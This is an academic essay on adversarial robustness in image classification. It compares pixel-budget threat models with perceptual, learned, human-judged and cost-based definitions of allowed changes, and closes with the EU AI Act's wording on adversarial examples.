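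Most visitors to an ordinary zoo wouldn't notice if it painted a mule to look like a zebra, but they still know that they are looking at zebras, because zoos rarely do this. Vandenburgh argues that a model's users can likewise know that its answers are right even if an attack is possible, provided that an attack is unlikely where the model is used. Keeping attackers away from the inputs can achieve this, and so can making the model robust. He makes an exception for places such as social media, where nobody can secure the inputs and many people have reason to mount sophisticated attacks. Most of the vision-language attacks fall under this exception.

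A weakness of this argument is that attackers choose their targets, so the likelihood of an attack can change quickly. Few people had a reason to deceive an image classifier that sorted pandas from gibbons. As more people rely on a model to interpret images, attackers gain more by deceiving it, and past incident reports become less useful for predicting attacks.

The likelihood of an attack also determines whether a defence is worth its cost. Suppose an undefended network gets 96% of ordinary pictures right and none of the attacked ones, while the 2023 network gets 93.27% and 71.07%. If a share p of all pictures comes from attackers, the defended network makes fewer errors overall when

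71.07 · p > (96 − 93.27) · (1 − p)

which holds when p is above about 3.7%. In a published comparison of other defences, which Gilmer and colleagues reproduce in Goodfellow's dissent, one defence was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice. Goodfellow considers it too optimistic to assume that there is never an attacker and too pessimistic to assume that there always is.

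Both thresholds rest on the assumptions that all errors are equally harmful and that attackers stay within the tested budget. If attackers instead crop the picture, knock over the sign or wait for an ordinary mistake, the defended network may be no more accurate than an undefended one on the attacked inputs and less accurate on the rest.

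## Whether robustness to small changes extends to larger ones

Most researchers who use small budgets accept that real attackers can go beyond them. They mainly justify these budgets by arguing that a model must withstand small changes before it can withstand anything worse. Carlini and colleagues write that robustness in an ℓp ball doesn't guarantee robustness against realistic attackers, but that a model without it will almost certainly fail against them. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. Mangal and colleagues call it a minimal requirement for using models safely where security is critical.

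### When an error in the ball matters elsewhere

Let B(x) be the ball around an original x, and let S(x) be the allowed set, which holds every changed input that a particular attacker could submit or that a natural process could produce. If B(x) lies entirely inside S(x), every error in the ball is also an error in the allowed set, so

accuracy under the worst change in S ≤ accuracy under the worst change in B

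A stronger attacker can do anything a weaker one can, so an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that scores 0% at 8/255 also scores 0% against an attacker who can upload any file. Gilmer and colleagues use the same reasoning to check experiments. If a paper reports a higher score against the stronger attacker, its search for errors was incomplete.

The inequality only gives an upper bound on accuracy in the allowed set. If training raises accuracy in the ball from 0% to 71%, accuracy in the allowed set may rise too or stay at zero.

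Many allowed sets don't contain the ball, and then the inequality doesn't apply. Suppose the lighting adds the same number of brightness levels to every value of an 8-bit CIFAR-10 picture. Only 17 of the resulting pictures lie within 8/255 of the original, while the ball holds about 10³⁷⁸⁰. A network can therefore misclassify many pictures in the ball and none of those 17. Fog can't produce most of the pictures in the ball either, nor can an attacker who has to work through a camera. Carlini and colleagues write that researchers commonly assume, often without saying so, that the attacker sets the model's inputs directly. They acknowledge that this assumption can be unrealistic for malware and text.

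Even an attacker with full control of the pixels may not be allowed to use every image in the ball. If the picture must still show the same thing, the whole ball is allowed only if no small change alters the true label. The argument that robustness to small changes is necessary therefore relies on this assumption, as inherited labels do.

Robustness in the ball gives a guarantee when every change that can occur lies inside it. Mangal and colleagues prove that if a model is both correct and certifiably stable on, say, 60% of inputs, its accuracy stays at 60% or more under any mix of perturbations within the budget. The proof requires that true labels don't change within the ball and that inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart. It doesn't require knowing in advance which perturbations will occur.

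Mangal and colleagues report the objection that the ball is too weak a test, because real attackers don't respect the limit, and also too strong, because it gives the attacker complete control over the model's input. They reply that ℓp robustness is the "bedrock" for other kinds of robustness, partly because its methods carry over. For example, a researcher can describe a rotation by its angle and limit the angle with the same mathematics that limits a pixel change. This is a good reason to develop the methods, but it doesn't mean that a network that withstands pixel changes will handle rotations any better. Adversarial training made Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST network much worse at handling shifts.

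Their other reason is that, in some experiments, training inside the ball also improved robustness outside it. Whether this happens generally is an empirical question.

### Changing the background of a digit

Gilmer and colleagues tested the best MNIST defence of the time, a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit and required only that the digit stay recognizable.

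The program treated every pixel brighter than 0.7 as ink, along with all pixels within two steps of one, counted horizontally and vertically. It left those pixels alone and could change the rest of the background by any amount. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. A larger budget couldn't have solved the problem, because a ball big enough to include these changes would also have included other digits, and the network would have had to give those digits the wrong label.

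A cruder attack drew a line across the digit in a random direction. It used no information about the network or its training data, yet the median number of attempts needed to cause an error was six. If every line was equally likely to cause an error, about one in eight or nine did. A line can occasionally make one digit look like another, but that is unlikely to explain such a high rate.

Carlini and colleagues would not call either result a break of the defence, because its designers never claimed that it could withstand such changes. But the tests show that a network can score well inside the ball and still have no protection against changes that leave the digit itself untouched. Even a score of 0% doesn't show that the defence made the network worse.

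### Noise, blur and fog

The best theoretical reason to expect some benefit outside the ball concerns random noise. Suppose someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a picture, and the model gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. If the errors all lie beyond a flat boundary, the distance from the picture to that boundary is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the same function as in randomized smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. In a CIFAR-10 picture, noise of this strength has a typical ℓ2 size of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a perturbation about 24 times smaller than the noise.

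Real boundaries can curve, which changes their distance from the original picture. But the isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about Gaussian distributions, guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within d of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. So if a model makes occasional errors on noisy copies, many of those copies are very close to an error.

Ford and colleagues presented evidence in 2019 that robustness to adversarial perturbations and robustness to Gaussian noise are related in real networks too. If so, errors on small adversarial perturbations aren't a separate kind of fault from errors on noisy inputs. For a flat decision boundary to be 0.5 away from an input, the usual ℓ2 budget, the error rate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has to fall to about one in 3.5 million, far too low to measure on 10,000 test pictures.

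Gilmer and colleagues describe an earlier result of this kind for an artificial data set with many dimensions. An attacker could reliably find errors even when a network's test error was below one in 100 million. The networks were already close to the best ℓ2 robustness possible at their error rates, so they could become much more robust only by making far fewer ordinary errors. Nobody had proved an equally tight connection for photographs.

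The link is specific to noise that points in every direction equally. Fog changes a picture very differently, and Yin and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial training cut a network's accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. The training also reduced robustness to changes in contrast, although it improved robustness to noise and blur.

To explain this, they added wave patterns of different frequencies to the test pictures. A low-frequency pattern varies slowly across the picture, as fog does, while a high-frequency pattern changes from one pixel to the next. The ordinary network performed well on low frequencies and badly on medium and high ones. Adversarial training improved results on medium and high frequencies but worsened them on low ones.

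Ordinary networks can rely heavily on fine detail. One reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only high-frequency detail, in pictures that looked plain grey to people. Adversarial training probably makes a network rely less on such detail, because an attacker can easily alter it with small changes. The network then depends more on coarse patterns of light and dark. Blur and noise mostly preserve these patterns, but fog does not.

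### Conflicts between norms

Robustness under one norm doesn't guarantee robustness under another, because neither of the two usual CIFAR-10 balls contains the other. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by 8/255 each, which gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh studied conflicts between robustness to different kinds of perturbation. Such a conflict can arise in a toy task where every picture has one strong pixel and 100 weak ones. The strong pixel is 1 in class A and 0 in class B, while the weak pixels are 0.54 in class A and 0.46 in class B. A classifier that looks only at the strong pixel withstands any ℓ∞ change below 0.5, but an attacker can fool it by changing that pixel alone. A classifier that averages the weak pixels fails if each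 of them shifts slightly more than 0.04 toward the other class, but an attacker who changes individual pixels has to alter at least eight.

No classifier can withstand both a one-pixel change of any size and an ℓ∞ change of 0.08. Lowering the weak pixels of a class A picture to 0.46 can produce the same picture as raising the strong pixel of a class B picture to 1. A classifier robust to both changes would have to label that picture both A and B, so any answer counts as an error for one of the originals.

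Real networks show a milder conflict. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against one of eight attacks at a particular strength. They scored each network against every attack over six sizes of change. A score of 100 means a network does as well as the best networks trained against that attack. The last column below averages the scores for six other attacks: ℓ1 perturbations, elastic warping, fog, snow, striped noise and changes to the compressed JPEG data.

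| ℓ∞ training budget (of 255) | Accuracy, unaltered | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Training with a small budget helps against every group of attacks tested, which supports the claim that ℓp robustness is a foundation for other kinds. Increasing the budget from 4 to 16 raises the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowers the score against every other group of attacks and the accuracy on unaltered pictures. A ranking based only on ℓ∞ would still place the network trained at 16 above the one trained at 4.

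The conflict is stronger in one direction than the other. Networks trained on ℓ2 perturbations kept most of their ℓ∞ robustness even at the largest budget. They scored 80.4 against ℓ∞ attacks and averaged 50.5 against the six other attacks. Kang and colleagues also found that training against several attacks at once didn't easily improve robustness to new ones.

### Attacks the network hasn't met in training

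Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* with more attacks and newer networks. The new version has 19 attacks, of which eight form the main test. Each attack is a function A that turns a picture x and a list of adjustable settings δ into a changed picture:

x′ = A(x, δ) with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The budget limits the attack's settings rather than the size of the pixel changes. In the snow attack, for instance, δ controls the brightness of individual snowflakes. Projected gradient descent searches for the settings most likely to cause an error. A human study checked that images at the tested strength still showed the same thing.

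The table compares three versions of ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer and larger network trained on more data but without adversarial training. The adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 5.

| Test | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | ConvNeXt-V2-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 87.3% |
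| ℓ∞ perturbations, 4/255 | 0.0% | 38.9% | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| JPEG data | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 0.0% |
| Elastic warping | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 39.1% |
| Wood-grain rings | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 34.4% |
| Colour glitches | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 21.4% |
| Coloured polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Uneven pixelation | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 15.5% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 4.0% |
| Striped noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 23.1% |
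| Average of the eight new attacks | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 19.2% |

Adversarial training made ResNet-50 more robust to all eight attacks, though the gains against polygons and striped noise were tiny. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline because of its higher average, but that advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, ℓ2 training averages 10.2% and ℓ∞ training averages 10.4%.

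An attacker limited to the ℓ∞ ball can make ConvNeXt-V2-large misclassify every picture, yet the model beats both adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 on six of the eight new attacks. This contradicts the claim that small-change robustness is necessary, taken literally, but it makes sense given the changes each attack allows. An attacker who can only warp a picture or draw polygons on it can't make most of the perturbations in the ball, so errors on those perturbations needn't affect the model's score on the new attacks.

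The comparison is unfair to adversarial training because the networks differ in size and training data. A better one is between two networks of about 89 million parameters from the original ConvNeXt family. The ordinary one averaged 9.7% accuracy on the eight attacks, and the one adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 averaged 22.3%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 83.8% to 76.1%. Adversarial training therefore helped this more modern design more than it helped ResNet-50. The best average in the main comparison was 27.7%, from DINOv2, which had no adversarial training.

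Kaufmann and colleagues found that their attacks with random settings gave results similar to those on ImageNet-C. When an attacker optimized the settings, the pattern across networks looked more like ℓp robustness. Adversarial training may therefore help partly because it prepares a network for an attacker who searches for its mistakes, whatever kind of change the attacker makes.

Adversarial training also combines well with more varied training pictures. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with PixMix, which mixes other images into the training pictures, averaged 15.0% accuracy against the new attacks. Adversarial training at 4/255 gave 37.3%, and both together gave 45.1%. Using both also gave higher accuracy on unaltered pictures than adversarial training alone (91.4% compared with 89.3%).

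### Photographs that nobody altered

Attacks and artificial fog alter existing test pictures. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether robustness to such changes also helps with new, unaltered photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including on ImageNetV2, a new test set whose makers repeated the original collection procedure.

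A more accurate model usually does better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues first removed this effect. They fitted a curve β through the results of ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the new pictures from accuracy on the standard test. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

ρ(f) = accuracy on new pictures − β(accuracy on standard pictures)

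A model can have positive effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Suppose, with invented accuracies, that an ordinary network gets 70% of standard pictures and 55% of new ones right, and that after adversarial training it gets 55% and 46.5%. If the curve predicts 39.8% on new pictures for a network with 55% standard accuracy, the adversarially trained network beats its prediction by 6.7 points. But it is still 8.5 points less accurate on new pictures than the ordinary network, and Taori and colleagues call this difference relative robustness.

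On ImageNetV2, models' robustness to ℓp attacks was almost uncorrelated with their effective robustness, which is their accuracy on the new photographs beyond what their ordinary accuracy would predict. The correlation was −0.05, compared with 0.24 for robustness to artificial corruptions.

The results were better for changes between neighbouring video frames, which look alike to people. The test scored each model on its worst frame within ten frames on either side of a chosen one. Robustness to ℓp attacks was the best predictor of stability here. Adversarial training also helped with ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The first two rows below are averages, and the third is for the network with the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-R.

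| New pictures | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| Video frames, YTBB-Robust | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | +22.7 points | +5.7 points |

For video, adversarial training reduced the harm done by small changes between frames but lowered accuracy overall. It both reduced the harm and raised overall accuracy only on the renditions. A likely reason is that a painted dog keeps its shape but loses the fine texture of fur, and adversarial training makes networks rely less on such texture.

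Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped with several natural shifts. It did little for ImageNetV2 at the time. The best such network reduced the expected loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one trained on 300 million pictures showed no benefit. Taori and colleagues didn't want their results to discourage research on adversarial examples, which they consider a real security problem whether or not they are related to natural changes.

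A later comparison, *OODRobustBench* (2024), tested 706 networks trained for adversarial robustness by attacking them on unfamiliar kinds of pictures and with unfamiliar kinds of perturbation. Robust accuracy dropped sharply, but networks that scored higher on the standard attack also tended to score higher in the new tests. This doesn't conflict with the correlation near zero that Taori and colleagues found, because they measured accuracy on photographs that nobody had attacked. A network's score on the standard attack can help predict how it ranks under related attacks, even if it doesn't help predict how it ranks in ordinary use.

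### Reusing a robust network for a new task

Some researchers value robustness to small changes for reasons unrelated to attackers. Engineers often take a network trained on ImageNet and retrain it for a task with fewer pictures, such as telling types of aircraft apart. Salman and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarially trained networks often did better than standard ones after such retraining, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. Croce and colleagues and Mangal and colleagues both include this among the wider benefits of ℓp robustness.

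Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, suggest a possible explanation. The internal features of robust networks seem closer to what people notice in a picture, and such features may be useful for more than one task. They add that this still needed confirmation, and that much research already relied on it as a hypothesis.

For this purpose, the budget is only a training setting. Engineers can try several values, retrain each network for the new task and keep the one that does best on new pictures. They don't have to show that an attacker would stay within the budget.

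## Ways to define the allowed changes without a small distance

A tester who gives up the pixel budget still has to say which changed inputs a model must get right, and where the right answers come from. To compare the proposals, suppose a photograph of a stop sign has three changed versions. The first is cropped to remove the roadside and then enlarged, the second has half the exposure, and the third has a sticker that someone put on the sign to make models read it as a speed limit. All three changes far exceed the usual pixel budgets, but people still see a stop sign in each version.

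The least drastic proposal is to pick a better norm. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, remarks that norms are convenient to implement and study, but that some are better than others for assigning an input's label to nearby inputs. An MNIST 7 and an MNIST 9 are 3.21 apart under ℓ2, although at least one pixel differs by 0.996. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 and often leaves the digit readable. ℓ2 therefore puts a different digit closer to the original than a noisy copy of it, while ℓ∞ puts the noisy copy closer. But requiring a small ℓ∞ distance still excludes all three stop signs.

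### Distances that imitate human vision

A perfect measure of similarity would place every pair of pictures that look alike within some limit, and every pair that look different outside it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that the usual norms meet neither condition. A slight rotation or shift leaves a picture looking much the same but produces a huge pixel distance. To show that pictures within the limit can look different, they recruited 399 people online to label pictures. Some people saw unaltered pictures, some saw versions altered to fool only a network, and some saw versions altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

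| Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4% to 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These results show that changes of the same size can affect people very differently. For CIFAR-10, the researchers produced this difference by keeping SSIM high in the second group and low in the third. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of two pictures, and equals 1 when the pictures are identical. The two CIFAR-10 limits are about twelve and three times the usual budgets, so the results don't show that the usual budgets are unsafe.

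SSIM therefore captures something that pixel distance misses, but it can also be misleading. A slightly rotated and shifted picture of a horse has an SSIM of only 0.36 with the original. When Sharif and colleagues swapped one actor's face for another's in a portrait, the SSIM was 0.95, higher than the 0.87 they got by adding noise to the portrait. Combining several measures doesn't easily solve the problem. Requiring a change to pass all of them excludes every harmless change that any one measure wrongly rules out, while requiring it to pass only one allows every harmful change that any one measure wrongly lets through.

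Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, start from an ideal distance, defined as how different two pictures look to people, with a threshold below which nobody can tell them apart. No program can compute this directly, so they use an approximation called LPIPS, which compares the responses of a neural network to the two pictures. At each position in each layer, the network produces a list of responses. The program scales every list to length 1, divides it by the square root of the number of positions in that layer, and joins all the lists into one long vector φ(x). An altered picture x′ then counts as an adversarial example if

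f(x′) ≠ y and ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε

Suppose a network has one layer with a single position, and its responses to a picture are (3, 4), which scale to (0.6, 0.8). If halving the exposure halves both responses, they scale to the same values, so the distance is zero even though every pixel has changed. Responses of (4, 3) would scale to (0.8, 0.6), at a distance of 0.28. Real networks don't respond in exact proportion to brightness, so the darker stop sign will be some distance from the original, and whether it stays within the limit depends on the network and on ε. The crop and the sticker are plainly visible, so a limit meant to allow only invisible changes should exclude both. Laidlaw and colleagues say that attacks with visible patches can fall outside their definition.

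Within those limits, the approach works fairly well. LPIPS correlated well with how noticeable online participants found seven kinds of adversarial change. The researchers then trained a network on the worst changes they could find within an LPIPS limit and tested it against five other attacks: ℓ2, ℓ∞, warping, recolouring and changes to JPEG data. On 100 ImageNet classes, it classified 32.5% of pictures correctly under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 adversarial training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ adversarial training. So a perceptual limit covers several kinds of change that pixel budgets treat separately.

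The changed input still keeps the original's true label, on the ground that nobody can see the change. The weakness is that LPIPS relies on the internal responses of a neural network, and adversarial examples exist because small changes can disrupt those responses. Sharif and colleagues quote Goodfellow and colleagues, who had called adversarial examples disappointing because many people had hoped that distance between network features would match distance as people see it.

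### Fixed families of changes

Another proposal lists the permitted kinds of change and gives each a range. If T is an operation on pictures and θ its settings, the allowed set for an original x is

S(x) = { T(x, θ) : θ ∈ Θ }

where Θ contains the permitted settings. For the stop sign, θ could consist of the position and size of the crop and the exposure. The definition then admits the first two versions, however many pixels they change, and excludes the sticker. The limits on rotation and shifting that Engstrom and colleagues used have this form.

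Every picture in the set is given the original's label, so somebody has to check that changes within the allowed ranges don't make that label wrong. This is easier than checking pictures one by one, but which ranges are safe depends on the task. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, gives rotation through a full circle as an example of a family of changes. A car in an aerial photograph is still a car after any rotation, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

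When the allowed changes are defined by a few settings, such as rotation angle and shift, a computer can search through them. For some types of change, it is also possible to prove that a model is robust to every allowed setting. But the number of combinations grows quickly with each added setting. Engstrom and colleagues tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift per picture, and adding 20 exposure levels would raise this to 15,500. This definition still limits the size of each change, but people can judge whether a 10-degree turn matters.

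The larger problem is that an attacker can choose a kind of change because the list of allowed changes omits it. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that any single, simply defined kind of change is probably insufficient, and points out that fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects are hard to describe mathematically.

### Variation learned from photographs

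Nobody has a formula for turning a sunny street into a snowy one. Robey's answer is to learn the change from two collections of pictures, one sunny and one snowy, which needn't show the same places. A generator G takes a sunny picture x and a short list of numbers δ, and returns a snowy version G(x, δ), with δ controlling, for instance, how much snow there is. The generator's parameters are those that

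minimise distance( distribution of snowy pictures, distribution of G(x, δ) )

where x is a random sunny picture and δ is random too. In the thesis, δ usually has two entries. The allowed set is every G(x, δ) with δ in a set Δ, and training works as it does for pixel perturbations, with the worst δ in place of the worst perturbation. The pixel ball is the special case G(x, δ) = x + δ.

The changes allowed by a generator trained on bright and dark photographs would include darkening the stop sign. They would probably not include cropping the image or adding the sticker, because neither set of photographs contains examples of those changes.

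Robey reports accuracy gains of up to 20 to 30 percentage points over adversarially trained classifiers when brightness or contrast changes. This comparison favours Robey's method, because adversarial training can make networks worse at handling contrast. A more informative test, on traffic signs, included ordinary networks among the alternatives. Robey's networks, trained only on light snow and similar conditions, were up to 15 points more accurate in harsher conditions than the best alternatives.

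Robey restricts the method to generators that preserve the label, but matching two distributions can't guarantee that they do. Suppose half the signs in each collection are stop signs and half are yield signs. A generator that turned every sunny stop sign into a snowy yield sign, and vice versa, would match the snowy collection perfectly. The generators in the thesis are designed to keep a picture's content separate from its style, which makes such a swap unlikely, but only somebody who looks at the results can rule it out. Certificates have a similar limitation, because a proof can cover everything that G produces, but real snow may look different from G's output.

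### People as judges

The most permissive definition drops the original altogether. Under the unrestricted threat model that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018, as Laidlaw and colleagues describe it, an adversarial example is any input that a classifier assigns to one class and people assign to another:

f(x′) ≠ h(x′)

where h(x′) is the label people give. All three stop signs are admissible, and so is a photograph of a different stop sign or one that an attacker drew from scratch. Nothing inherits a label, because people supply one for each picture.

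Brown and colleagues built a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any picture that clearly showed one or the other, and a model lost if it confidently gave the wrong answer. Models could decline to answer, because otherwise a single ordinary mistake would defeat a model that was right 99.9% of the time. But a model that always declined would never lose, so the rules also required models to answer most ordinary pictures.

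This definition comes closest to what most people mean by a mistake, but it is the hardest to test. No finite number of pictures can prove that a model is always right. Progress is also hard to measure. A score of 71% under a pixel budget measures how often a particular search failed within a particular set of allowed changes, but the result of an open contest depends on who entered and how hard they tried.

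The experiment by Sharif and colleagues suggests how to use human judges while keeping the original as a point of comparison. They had different people label the original and the altered picture, so that nobody's answer for one could influence the answer for the other. People shown the hand-edited digits saw something other than the original digit, and they rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5 on average, so they weren't just guessing at unreadable shapes.

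### Limits set by cost or use

Where a deliberate attacker is the concern, the tester can start from what that attacker can afford or needs to preserve. A cost limit admits every input that costs less to make than it earns:

S(x) = { x′ : W(x, x′) < g }

Dalvi and colleagues used a cost limit for spam. A use limit admits every input that still does its job, which for malware means that the program runs and does its damage. Both rules would admit the cropped and the darkened stop sign if an attacker had any reason to make them. The cost limit would admit the sticker if it cost little, and the use limit would admit it if the attacker only needed drivers to keep seeing a stop sign.

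Unlike the other definitions, a use limit can let a tester find the true label of a changed input without asking people or relying on the original's label. For example, the tester can run an altered program in isolation and see whether it still encrypts the victim's files. This shows only what the program did in that test, since malware may behave differently elsewhere, but it is far better evidence than the number of changed bytes. There is usually no such test for pictures, so the tester still has to ask people.

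A limit on the attacker's cost can amount to a limit on a norm. Lowd and Meek's cost function adds up a cost for each changed word, so the messages below a given total cost form a weighted ℓ1 ball (the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes). A computer can search that ball, and methods for ℓ1 certificates can in principle be adapted to it. Unlike an ordinary budget, this one gives a reason for the radius and the weights. For example, the radius should grow if a spammer's profit margins improve. But costs are often unknown, and they fall suddenly when someone publishes a tool.

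The definitions treat the three stop signs as follows. "Certificate" means a proof for the whole allowed set.

| Limit | Crop | Half exposure | Sticker | Source of the true label | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel budget | out | out | out | original | yes |
| Perceptual distance | out | depends on the network | out | original | no sound method |
| Crops and exposures | in | in | out | original, once somebody has checked the ranges | for some families |
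| Learned from bright and dark photographs | out | in | out | original, if the generator preserves it | only for what the generator produces |
| Human judges | in | in | in | people, for each picture | no |
| Attacker's cost | in, if it pays | in, if it pays | in, if it pays | people or an experiment | if the cost is a simple sum |
| Remaining use | in | in | in | people or an experiment | rarely |

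The rows that handle the sticker best are those for which proof is hardest.

### The objection that likeness has no formula

Mangal and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable. They argue that no one can specify, in a form a certifier could use, what it means in general for two images to mean the same thing. A second neural network could make that judgment, but the specification would then depend on the network's opaque inner workings. A norm is crude but can't be fooled, whereas in the worst case an attacker could fool both the classifier and the second network with the same picture. Any certificate based on the second network would therefore be unsound, because it could declare a model safe where an error exists.

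The objection is right about certificates that depend on a learned judge, and it is a strong reason not to base proofs on LPIPS. It is weaker as a defence of the pixel ball, because giving every image in the ball the original's label also assumes that the changes preserve meaning, even if the formula doesn't state that assumption.

The best reply is to keep the allowed set and the claim about meaning separate, and to measure the second. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, supply the mathematics, although they don't offer it as a reply to this objection. They describe a source of changes by a rule Q that turns each original into a random changed version. They then turn the usual silent assumption into an explicit quantity, the share c of changed inputs whose true label differs from the original's. If a model is right on a share a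 of originals, and its answer changes on a share s of changed inputs, they prove that

accuracy on changed inputs ≥ a − c − s

Suppose a model is right about 95 of 100 originals, and each original has one changed version. If the true label changes in 2 cases and the model's answer changes in 5, the model is still right about at least 88 of the changed versions, because at most 7 of its 95 correct answers can become wrong.

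This definition doesn't require a formula for similarity. Q can be a crop, a program that adds snow, or a person placing a sticker, and people can estimate c by checking a random sample of the changed pictures. If they check 300 and find no changed labels, c is below 1% with 95% confidence.

An attacker won't choose at random, however, and a value of c measured on random crops is weak evidence about the worst crops. The same subtraction works for the worst case if c is the share of originals that have any allowed version with a different true label. Suppose a certificate shows that a model is right on 60% of originals and gives the same answer throughout their allowed sets. If c is 3%, the model is right about every allowed version of at least 57% of originals. Finding that 3% is difficult because somebody has to search for changes that mislead people, as Tramèr and colleagues did with digits.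 The search can miss some, so the guarantee would be partly mathematical and partly empirical. A guarantee for a pixel ball has the same limitation, but testers usually assume that c is zero without checking.

Tibo and colleagues also define a version of the ball that leaves out every input whose true label differs from the original's. Every remaining input can therefore correctly inherit the original's label, but no program can compute this set without access to the true label of every input in the ball. Another version keeps only inputs that could occur naturally. They consider this version suitable for changes in how data are gathered, but think the full ball is more relevant to malicious attacks because an attacker can submit unnatural inputs.

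### Four choices in a claim of robustness

The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a definition general enough to include all of these proposals. In their account, a claim that something is robust is incomplete until it specifies four things:

- the target T, which is supposed to stay stable
- the modifier M, which changes
- the domain D, the set of changes to M that count
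- the tolerance α, the largest acceptable change in T

T is robust to M if, for every m in D,

d( T, T when someone sets M to m ) ≤ α

where d measures how much the target has changed. For a classifier that detects COVID-19 in x-rays, the target could be its accuracy in use, the modifier the source of the pictures, and the domain a list of x-ray machines. If accuracy is 90% on the original machine and the tolerance is 3 percentage points, it must be at least 87% on every machine in the list. This test requires no distance between pictures and no inherited labels, because each new patient has their own diagnosis.

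The minimal-change premise is then one choice of domain. In a standard robustness test, the target is the model's answer, the modifier is the input, the tolerance is zero, and the domain is the ball around the original input. The premise combines two assumptions, that the right answer is the same everywhere in the ball and that the ball contains all the changes worth worrying about. Giving every input in the ball the original's label requires only the first assumption, but claiming that the model is secure requires both. Most of the proposals in this section are meant to make the second assumption more plausible without losing the first.

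Freiesleben and Grote say that the user chooses the domain, that the choice always depends on the context, and that a universal domain makes little sense because any model will perform badly on some data. Every change inside the domain counts equally, however unlikely, so one rare failure refutes a claim of robustness, a standard that suits deliberate attacks. The tolerance can vary with the stakes, and they would set it much lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that catches e-mails from fraudulent publishers.

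The account doesn't say how to choose a domain, and it doesn't remove the problem of the true label. If the target is the model's answer, a model that still answers 8 after the digit has really changed to a 3 counts as robust. If the target is accuracy, somebody has to supply the labels. Freiesleben and Grote also keep the older description of adversarial changes as imperceptible, although their opening example of a small, targeted manipulation is a coloured patch in front of a self-driving car's camera, which anyone could see.

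### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Surveys of the field often include imperceptibility in the definition of an adversarial perturbation. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) defines adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, non-random changes that maximise a model's error, and treats noise and other natural changes as a separate branch of robustness.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar division without mentioning size. High-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. A separate paragraph on security requires them to resist outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities. The listed attacks include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", termed adversarial examples or model evasion in the Act. This wording is nearly identical to the attacker-based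 definition, and it covers the sticker as well as an invisible perturbation.

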